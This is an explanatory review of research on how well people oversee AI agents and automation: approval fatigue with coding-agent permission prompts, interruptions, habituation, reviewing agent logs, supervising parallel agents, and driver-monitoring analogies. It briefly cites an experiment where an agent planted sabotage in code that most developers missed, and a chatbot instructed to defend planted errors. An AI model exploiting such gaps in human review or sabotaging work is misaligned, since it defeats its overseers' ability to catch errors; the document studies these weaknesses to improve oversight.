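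The researchers should also keep everyone in their assigned group when analysing the results. People who get a phone may give up more often or switch to a laptop, and leaving them out would bring back the self-selection that random assignment was meant to remove. A third of the drafts would contain errors, which is probably far more than most reviewers see at work and may keep them unusually alert. A longer version could spread a few errors over several weeks of ordinary drafts, giving reviewers time to get used to the AI being right.

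## What happens when AI agents ask for approval in the middle of other work?

The doctor can choose when to open a draft, but someone working alongside an AI agent often can't choose when to check it, because the agent stops and asks for permission whenever it reaches an action it may not take alone. In the experiments on prescribing and nursing, other demands interrupted people's checks. With an agent, the request for a check interrupts the person's other work, which they may care about more.

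### Why a quick yes is tempting

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it shows the proposed action before running a command or changing a file, and waits for the person to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a common result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

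Suppose a programmer is writing a report when her agent, which is fixing a bug in another window, asks to run "python3 setup.py". She has to stop writing, remember what she told the agent to do, and work out, with little information from the prompt, why this command would help and what it might change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that this command looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so she has to open the script to check it properly. Meanwhile, according to the memory-for-goals model, her memory of where she was in the report fades.

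When an agent asks for approval while someone is writing, she can restart it with one click and go back to her work. If she refuses, she may have to explain what the agent should do instead. Any harm from a bad approval may appear only later, so answering quickly brings an immediate reward and rarely a penalty. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

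Many prompts also give people little to review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that prompts about file edits often include a preview of the changes, but most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). All 290 reports describe failures, so they don't show how often approvals fail.

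Salerno and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. Most said they look more closely at certain kinds of request, such as those to write or delete files (76.6%). This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if people can recognise a risky request at a glance; "python3 setup.py", for example, could delete files even though nothing in the command shows it.

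### Warnings that arrive in the middle of a task

Research on computer security shows how much the timing of a prompt can matter. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on security messages that arrive during other work. In the first, 24 people in a brain scanner accepted or rejected permission requests from browser extensions. They had already learned which permissions were malicious and passed a quiz on them. Each person judged 18 requests while holding a seven-digit code in memory, 18 just after recalling a code, and 18 with no code to remember.

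People responded wrongly to 22.9% of the requests while holding a code in memory, 8.8% just after recalling one, and 7.4% when they had no code. The memory task roughly tripled the error rate, but most of the increase disappeared if the request arrived a few seconds later. The percentages correspond to 99, 38 and 32 of the 432 requests in each condition, so they seem to combine malicious requests that people accepted with harmless ones they rejected. They don't show whether people holding a code became too willing to approve requests.

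The scans suggest that people may have made more errors because they struggled to recall which permissions were malicious. The medial temporal lobe, a brain region involved in recalling facts, was less active when people judged requests while remembering a code than without one. People with larger drops in activity also tended to have larger increases in errors, and the drop accounted for about 27% of the variation in that increase. But a correlation among 24 people is imprecise and can't show that the lower activity caused the errors.

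In the second experiment, 856 online participants watched a 30-second video, summarised it on another website and copied a code to receive payment. At one of nine moments, chosen at random for each person, a message appeared, offering to remove unwanted software from their computer. It looked identical to a real message from Google's Chrome browser and stayed until they responded or closed the page.

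| When the message appeared | People who ignored it |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
| Waiting for a file to process | 24.5% |
| After the video | 43.8% |
| When the first page loaded | 44.8% |
| Switching to another website | 46.3% |
| Moving the mouse to close the page | 74.5% |
| Typing the summary | 77.9% |
| During the video | 79.4% |
| Copying the payment code | 87.2% |

The differences were large, and they remained after Jenkins and colleagues accounted for how long each message was on the screen. People were most likely to respond when they had nothing to do but wait. They were considerably less likely to respond even during a natural break between two activities, perhaps because they were already thinking about the next step.

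However, if the programmer ignores an approval prompt, her agent usually waits, which wastes time but does no harm. The danger is that she will approve the command without reading it. Jenkins and colleagues have only indirect evidence on this. Among the people who responded, those in the middle of a task moved the mouse faster and more directly than those between tasks or waiting, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less thought. The experiment did not test whether their answers were worse.

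### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of approval prompts in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

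The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 11.5% to 15.7%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

We can't tell from the study how much interruptions contributed to this, because no group reviewed the same commands without other work to do. If undistracted testers had stopped 80% of them, coding at the same time would explain most of the failures, but it would explain almost none if they had stopped 15%.

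The testers also had less reason to be careful than most programmers, because they were not working on their own projects and would have lost little if a command had deleted everything. Some may even have noticed the danger and approved the command because it could only damage a test environment. But knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. It is hard to say which influence was stronger.

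Anthropic published the results to support a product change that made an automatic check, rather than manual approval, the default for many users. The company therefore had little incentive to look for conditions in which human reviewers do well, though that doesn't make the count of 143 wrong. Its earlier post acknowledged that the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The 13.6% applies to people who had to approve commands while doing other work, most of whom were probably not reviewing carefully.

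Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. They may be, but the approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of commands if 98% were harmless. The rise from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post doesn't show that people have become less careful either, since the agent may now propose fewer bad commands.

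Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. This contrast shows that people don't click "yes" to everything, but it exaggerates the difference in how carefully they check. People can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas they seldom have a preference about a routine command. A plan also normally arrives before the work starts, when the person is still thinking about the task and may not have turned to anything else. Any of these differences could explain the higher rejection rate.

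People's settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Many of these users' commands run without anyone seeing a prompt, so there is no approval for distraction to affect.

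### Getting used to prompts, and expecting them to be safe

Two other explanations for the testers' misses would apply even if they had not been in the middle of a task. One is habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A programmer who has clicked through 60 similar permission requests may stop reading them even if she has nothing else to do. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate, since people may not notice or admit that they have become less careful.

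Each tester in Anthropic's study saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% caught early on and the 5% caught later come from different people. The fall looks like habituation, but testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them, which would have put more careless people in the later group from the start. Testers may also have been tired or eager to finish by then. Habituation during the session can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, although some may have brought the habit of clicking through prompts from earlier work.

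The other explanation is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport security officers, and in drivers looking for hazards.

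People may miss rare targets because they need more evidence before they say that one is present. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) examines this shift in decision criterion in a meta-analysis. People may also get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that drifting attention was the main cause of the misses. If so, people with no second task can still miss rare targets because their minds wander.

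People in these experiments search pictures, while a permission prompt may contain a single line of text, so the difficulty of finding a small object in a crowded image doesn't apply to prompts. People probably still develop the habit of giving the usual answer, because someone who has approved every command so far can click before reading the next one.

The effects of habituation and rarity are hard to separate in Anthropic's study because each safe prompt added to a tester's repetitive clicking and also gave her more reason to believe that dangerous commands were rare. If she began with no idea how common they were and updated her estimate by Laplace's rule of succession, she would put the chance that the next command was dangerous at 1 in 7 after five safe prompts and 1 in 52 after fifty. She might then read less because reading seemed less worthwhile, even if the prompts still caught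 her attention as much as before.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so we also can't tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or just less willing to object. Suppose they rejected 3% of safe commands early on, the same share of prompts that users reject in ordinary use. If that rate stayed at 3%, the fall in their catch rate from 17% to 5% would mean their sensitivity (d') dropped from about 0.93 to 0.24. If it fell to 0.5% instead, their sensitivity would have stayed the same and only their willingness to object (the decision criterion) would have changed. Alternatively, testers may have judged the commands they read as well as before, but read about 70% fewer.

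To separate the effects of interruption, habituation and rarity, an experimenter would have to change them one at a time. If interruption matters, people should catch fewer dangerous commands when prompts arrive while they are typing than while they are waiting, even if both groups have seen the same number of prompts. If habituation matters, people should be more likely to miss a dangerous command at the sixtieth prompt than at the sixth, even if the proportion of dangerous commands stays the same throughout. If rarity matters, people should catch a larger share of the dangerous commands when there are ten among 60 prompts than when there is only one.

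### When approving is the only job

People can do much better under easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. In one group, 34 people read plain-language prompts and allowed or refused each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

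The 34 participants blocked 59.6% of these seven actions and allowed 94.1% of the ones the task required. They could tell the two kinds apart fairly well (sensitivity of about 1.8) but were reluctant to refuse (criterion of about 0.66). The 59.6% includes an action that many may have considered helpful, since 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. They blocked about 68% of the other six. Each decision took them about eight seconds.

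The testers' coding work is only one possible explanation for the difference between this 59.6% and Anthropic's 13.6%. Yan's participants also had clearer prompts, far fewer of them, and a much higher proportion of bad actions. Most of the bad actions in Yan's study were unwanted rather than dangerous. The comparison shows that people don't approve everything an agent proposes, but it doesn't show how much each of these conditions helped.

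Results from another group in Yan's study suggest that showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to make them check well. An AI model had already approved eight of the actions for these 44 people, leaving ten prompts, seven of which were for unwanted actions. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the people who had 18 prompts. This doesn't rule out habituation or the low-prevalence effect, because 18 prompts may be too few for people to become habituated, and unwanted actions were common in both groups.

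### Reviewing after the agent has finished

A person can avoid most of these interruptions by letting the agent work and reviewing the result at a convenient time. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, notes that the developers' tasks were small enough that they didn't have to watch the agent and could review its work more easily afterward. But a review at the end comes too late to prevent damage the agent has already done, and the reviewer has a longer record to check.

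Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington tested how well people cope with such records in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The agent carried out tasks in a web browser and kept a log of its steps, with explanations and screenshots. Each of three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

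In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and comparing the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 gave a wrong result. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. Participants found the logs long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing something. Since everyone ran several tasks at once, the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed more with only one.

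The second study gave people finished tasks and three ways to review them. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a summary linked statements to screenshots, and a checklist listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking may partly reflect which errors were easier to find.

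People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Reviewers who follow the agent's steps can miss errors because one wrong detail in a sensible process can make the answer wrong. For example, the agent might open the right page on the right website and then use the wrong price.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the checklist to the full log and highlighted the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard log, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and average confidence ratings the researchers report.

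| | Standard log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants caught the same number of errors with and without the new interface, but with it they found errors about 40 seconds faster and were more confident that the agent was right when they missed one. With so few participants, both the time saved and the increase in confidence are uncertain. The extra confidence could be harmful outside the laboratory, where someone who feels sure of an answer has less reason to look again or ask a colleague.

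These participants had no second task and could check the answers on the web. A soft limit of five minutes per answer may have hurried them a little, but they still missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Removing interruptions would therefore not be enough to make people catch these errors reliably. Code can be just as hard to review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents and ran tests that could not have exposed the silent defect.

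### Supervising several agents at once

Waiting for an agent gives people a good opportunity to review its work, but many use the time to start another agent. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who did this regularly. Most ran two to four agents at a time, most commonly three. In Jenkins and colleagues' experiment, people were most likely to respond to a message while they were waiting, so a developer who starts another agent during every wait has fewer moments when they are likely to respond.

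Even one agent can produce more than a person can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that coding agents write about six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. They also cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that an agent had put in their code.

Each additional agent gives the developer more to read, and the agents' requests compete for her attention. If each agent needs two minutes of attention in every ten, five agents take up all of her time, even if their requests never overlap. If two requests arrive together, she has to make one agent wait or hurry one of her answers. A request from one agent can also interrupt her check of another agent's work, so she may lose her place, as the nurses seem to have done. She might then approve one agent's change while still thinking about what she told the other.

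Some of these problems already occur in practice. Long and colleagues' interviewees often missed errors and requests for clarification, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer. One could not remember what they had told an agent in another window. In a second group of 16 developers, mostly fairly new to running agents in parallel, 11 said they had missed changes in an agent's status, 10 were unsure when to intervene, and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made its decisions.

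Those 16 developers then tried ParallelPilot, a tool that helps people plan tasks for several agents and shows which agents need attention. Each worked on one project with the tool and one without it. With the tool, they completed 5.7 of six tasks on average, compared with 4.2 without it, and ran about one more agent at their busiest. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

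The experiment didn't require participants to review code, so some of the extra completed tasks may have contained errors that nobody noticed. A tool that shows when an agent needs attention can stop a developer from overlooking a request, but she still has to decide whether to approve it. None of these studies measured how the catch rate changes as people supervise more agents. Foroughi and colleagues found that people missed more failures on automated displays when their workload was high, which suggests that the catch rate would fall. However, a developer can pause an agent or return to its work later, which people watching a live display could not do.

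## Can a careless review be recognised by the reviewer or by the system?

A developer who realises that she is approving work without checking it properly can pause the agent or come back later. If she doesn't realise, software might be able to warn her, as long as careless reviewing leaves a trace in what she types, clicks or looks at. Researchers have looked for such traces in people working with AI, and some cars already monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

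*Looks Fine to Me* began with interviews with 12 regular AI users, who differed in how well they noticed their own carelessness. One said they knew when they were skipping checks, so they called it a problem of discipline. Another said they might not realise they were skipping checks when they were really busy, and a third noticed only when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. People can describe only the lapses they eventually noticed, so interviews can't show how many they missed.

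### Confident about broken code

In the main experiment, the researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. In each task, an AI agent wrote a function directly into the participant's file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it, and they were warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Of the agent's six solutions, two were correct, two failed the checks with a comment that explained the fault, and two contained a silent defect that the checks did not catch.

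Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They answered 4 or 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 cases where the defect remained. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had succeeded, averaging 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones in the first three tasks.

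The researchers then showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Even so, average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 in the second half. Shaw and Nave's participants were likewise about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

Confidence was also a poor guide to which defects were hard to find.

| What the faulty code did | Resolved | Average confidence | Average minutes |
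|---|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Listed people who attended two classes in only one | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Kept a machine's first status reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Kept a member's first-listed waiting-list request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
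| Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

The experiment did not interrupt anyone or give them a second task, so it can't show whether distraction makes people worse at judging their own checks. It does show that people can misjudge their checks without distraction.

### Checks that could not fail

Most participants had a reason to feel confident, because they had checked something. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks. In 23 cases, the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of those 35, the participant did not see what the evidence meant, much like the students who opened every reading on the space capsule and still followed the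 wrong diagnosis.

The refund defect shows that a sensible check can miss an error. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily have exposed it, nor would testing a cancelled charge, although cancellations were part of the task. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should then be zero.

A reviewer who asks herself whether she checked the code can therefore usually say yes truthfully. She would learn more by asking whether her check would have had a different result if the code had been wrong. Answering that question takes some knowledge of what can go wrong. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

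Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative than their confidence. Thoroughness averaged 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person with themselves, because someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones.

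This is the best sign in the experiment that people have some insight into their own checking, but they gave the ratings at the end of each task. Someone who has just found and fixed a defect has good reason to think she was thorough. To find out whether feeling careless could serve as a warning, researchers would need to collect the ratings partway through, before people have found anything.

### After a visible failure

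Participants did better in the second half of the experiment, resolving 18 of 35 silent defects compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and so may the results they saw at the halfway point. After learning that they had failed a task they thought they had done well, one participant suspected a trap and checked more carefully, but reviewers at work seldom get a list of the errors they missed.

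A failed check may also have made people more careful, perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive because only six people had the tasks in the second order.

As a baseline, participants resolved roughly 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. The failure may have raised their success from about 40% to 50%, which could easily be chance. Most of the contrast comes from the one success in 11, and it is hard to see why a failure followed by a success should make people less likely to resolve a silent defect than no failure at all. The silent defect was always the last task of the round in that order, so fatigue or eagerness to finish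 may have contributed.

### What typing, gaze and heart rate revealed

Each participant wore smart glasses that filmed what they saw and tracked their eyes, and a watch that measured their heart rate and breathing. Software logged the screen, keyboard and cursor.

Time was one of the clearest signs. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But some of the extra time must have been spent fixing the defect, so the longer times were partly a result of success. Time is also misleading when tasks differ. Participants were quickest on the refund task and did best on it, while they spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the back-to-back classes task and all but one missed the defect. An alarm for reviews shorter than seven minutes would have flagged many successful ones.

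Participants also spent more of their time not typing when they resolved the defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%). During these pauses, they were probably reading the code or thinking about cases that might break it. A person in a laboratory has little else to do when she stops typing, but at work she may have stopped to pick up her phone, so long pauses could not be assumed to show careful review there.

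Eye movements gave conflicting results. Across all participants, those who resolved a defect made fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per minute. But the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute when they succeeded. The first result seems to have reflected differences between people more than differences between good and bad reviews. The watch's measurements did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones.

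### Copying, pasting and asking again

A larger study, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), looked for signs of carelessness in ordinary browser activity. Its 77 participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word article about sneezing, and plan a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each attempt. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers, 11 for the article and 20 for the trip, and told it to defend them if challenged. For these two tasks, they measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors left in a person's final answer. For the rankings, they compared how well people did with and without the chatbot.

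A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and any pause longer than three seconds. Liu and colleagues cut these records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. They describe five patterns:

| Task | More planted errors accepted | Fewer planted errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copied and pasted one to three times, sometimes editing afterwards |
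| Article and trip | (no matching pattern) | Read the task page before doing anything else |
| Ranking | Returned to the chatbot before placing each item | Read its answer, then placed the items without going back |
| Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Made small edits at particular places |
| Ranking | Paused for a long time, then wrote and rewrote a message to the chatbot | (no matching pattern) |

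Some of these patterns partly overlap with the over-reliance they are meant to reveal. For example, a person who pastes a paragraph and never edits it will keep every error it contains. Whether the person reads the task first is a more useful sign, because it can be observed before they accept any output. A monitor could detect that they had skipped this step in time to warn them.

The last pattern in the table complicates the finding about pauses. The nine people whose records showed it seem to have had doubts, since they stopped and then asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" However, they asked the same chatbot that had made the error. The researchers quote one participant who had argued with it and ended up convinced. A pause alone doesn't show whether someone will test the code or ask the AI another question, and only the test brings in evidence from outside the AI.

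It is unknown how well these patterns would predict a missed error. The software found 154 groups of similar stretches. Liu and colleagues kept a group only if people's average over-reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than 0.15 between the data used to form the group and data they had set aside. Of the 54 groups that passed, 18 were associated with unusually high or low over-reliance. Because the researchers chose the groups for passing this test, the result does not show how often a warning based on them would be right. They acknowledge that they have too little data to build a predictive model. The 15-minute limit may also have caused some of the hurried behaviour, including in people who would have checked more carefully with more time.

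### Supervising a car

Driving offers more real-world experience of monitoring people's attention. A partially automated car steers, keeps its speed and slows down for traffic, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over whenever the system makes a mistake. The car may give no warning of the mistake, as with a silent defect in an AI output.

Cars with more automation can ask the driver to take over. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* cites experiments in which phone calls, smartphone use and conversations with a passenger left drivers less aware of the traffic before such a request. According to the same paper, drivers take over more accurately when they have more time and respond better to requests that combine sight and sound. Without a request, a driver looking at a phone has only their own glances at the road to rely on.

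In March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was meant eventually to drive itself, but it still depended on an operator in the driver's seat. The operator had to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency.

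According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the driving system never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator looked down towards her phone, which had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, about six seconds before the impact. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

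The investigators named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and regarded her long glances away as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and spent nearly a third of the final trip looking down. A single crash can't show how much the automation contributed, since people also use phones in cars they drive themselves. The crash does illustrate the danger of a design that relies on the operator's attention. Uber's software delayed emergency braking for one second to give the operator time to act, and the company had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement in Volvo's simulations.

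Investigators would not have learned of the problem from the operator's account. She told them she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no activity. She had strong reasons to give a favourable account, so the case is poor evidence about how well people know their own attention, but better evidence that an organisation can't rely on asking them after something has gone wrong.

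Uber could have discovered the operator's inattention before the crash, because a camera inside the car filmed the operator. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company used them to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone rules, but NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. When testing resumed, Uber put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera system that sent an immediate alert when the driver looked away for several seconds and reported it to a supervisor. The investigators judged that these changes began to address the company's poor oversight, but did not measure whether operators became more attentive.

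### Learning to satisfy the sensor

Two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed ordinary drivers for a month. In the first, 29 people drove a Volvo that could steer itself but required them to keep their hands on the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they used electronics, ate or groomed themselves more often with the automation on than off. One group did these things for more than 30% of the time the automation was on. Drivers chose when to turn it on, so they may have saved these activities for easy stretches of road, but the result fits the idea that people look for something else to do when a machine takes over.

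The second study tested what happens when the car warns a driver who seems inattentive. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) explains that the car inferred attention from small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, it added sounds, then slowed down and locked them out of the automation for the rest of the trip. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use them to monitor attention.

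Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, roughly one every three miles. They usually responded by nudging the wheel within about three seconds, and only 72 reminders escalated. Sixteen ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

The reminders were less good at getting people to watch the road. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Video showed drivers doing other things, looking away and taking both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the reminders. They had learned how long they could ignore the road and what they had to do when the light flashed. Someone who saw only the escalations might have wrongly concluded that the drivers were becoming more careful.

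The sensor also made the opposite mistake. In about half of the alerts, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. People who often get such alerts learn to treat them as a prompt to nudge the wheel and as only weak evidence that they have been careless.

The study can't show whether reminders do more good than harm, because nobody drove the same car without them. It also analysed behaviour only during the alerts and the ten seconds before and after, so it did not measure distraction over whole trips. Many short lapses may still be safer than a few long ones, although IIHS points out that frequent enough lapses could cancel the benefit. In an IIHS survey, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, the vast majority of drivers who had received reminders found them helpful and felt safer with them. But a driver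 who feels safer may feel freer to look at a phone.

### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Mueller and colleagues note that no driver-monitoring system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so they all have to infer attention from behaviour. A camera can show that a driver is nudging the wheel while watching a video, but not whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

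People may pay less attention within minutes when a task is partially automated. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) had 20 people drive a simulator in six stretches of five to six minutes, half of them partially automated. Throughout, they listened to a series of tones and pressed a button for the high ones. An electrical brain response to those tones, which researchers use as an indicator of attention, was smaller when the automation was on. We might expect a larger response if automation had simply freed some of their attention. The researchers suggest that people may devote less attention overall when a task is easy, but they call for further work. A weaker response to a tone also doesn't mean that a driver would have missed a pedestrian.

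*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews similar evidence from aviation. In one simulator experiment, pilots' thoughts drifted to unrelated matters more often at higher levels of automation when they had nothing to do. People don't always know when their minds are wandering, so they can't always report it. Gouraud and colleagues propose using physical signs of mind wandering, such as a change in the brain's alpha waves, to detect operators who have stopped following what the machine is doing. This might one day suit a cockpit or a control room, but few people would wear electrodes for routine tasks such as approving an email.

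### What a monitor could record during a review

Software for reviewing documents or code can detect inattention more easily than a car can, because checking often requires a particular action that the software can record. The doctor can't compare a draft with the medication list unless she has seen the list. Her app could record whether she opened the list before pressing "Send", which would be better evidence about her check than her pulse or the number of her eye movements. For code, software could record whether anyone ran a test involving a refund.

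Such a record would still lead to both false alarms and missed careless reviews. A warning would be a false alarm if the doctor remembered stopping the tablet or had the patient's record open on another screen. She might also open the list without taking anything in, and the system would miss it. Once she learns that opening the list clears the warning, she could start tapping it just for that purpose, as drivers nudge the steering wheel to silence an attention warning. A request to confirm that she has checked would be even easier to satisfy without checking.

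There is also a limit to how specific the record can be. *Looks Fine to Me* could separate useful tests from useless ones because the researchers had planted the defects and knew what would reveal them. If software could work out in advance which test would expose an error, it could run that test itself. For errors nobody has anticipated, software has to rely on indirect signs such as time and pauses.

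The pauses in that experiment allow a rough estimate of how well such a monitor would perform. The average pauses for resolved and missed defects were 1.29 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a warning threshold halfway between the averages would flag 74% of the reviews that missed a defect and 26% of those that caught one. If 20 of a programmer's next 100 reviews were careless enough to miss a defect, the monitor would flag about 15 of them and 21 of the 80 good ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. It would probably do worse in practice, because this estimate uses the same 71 cases in which the researchers found the pattern, and because phone use could also affect the pauses.

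Comparing each person with their own usual behaviour should help, since both the thoroughness ratings and the eye movements meant something different within people than between them. But a personal baseline has to come from a period of good reviewing. If someone has approved most drafts unread for months, the software will treat that as normal.

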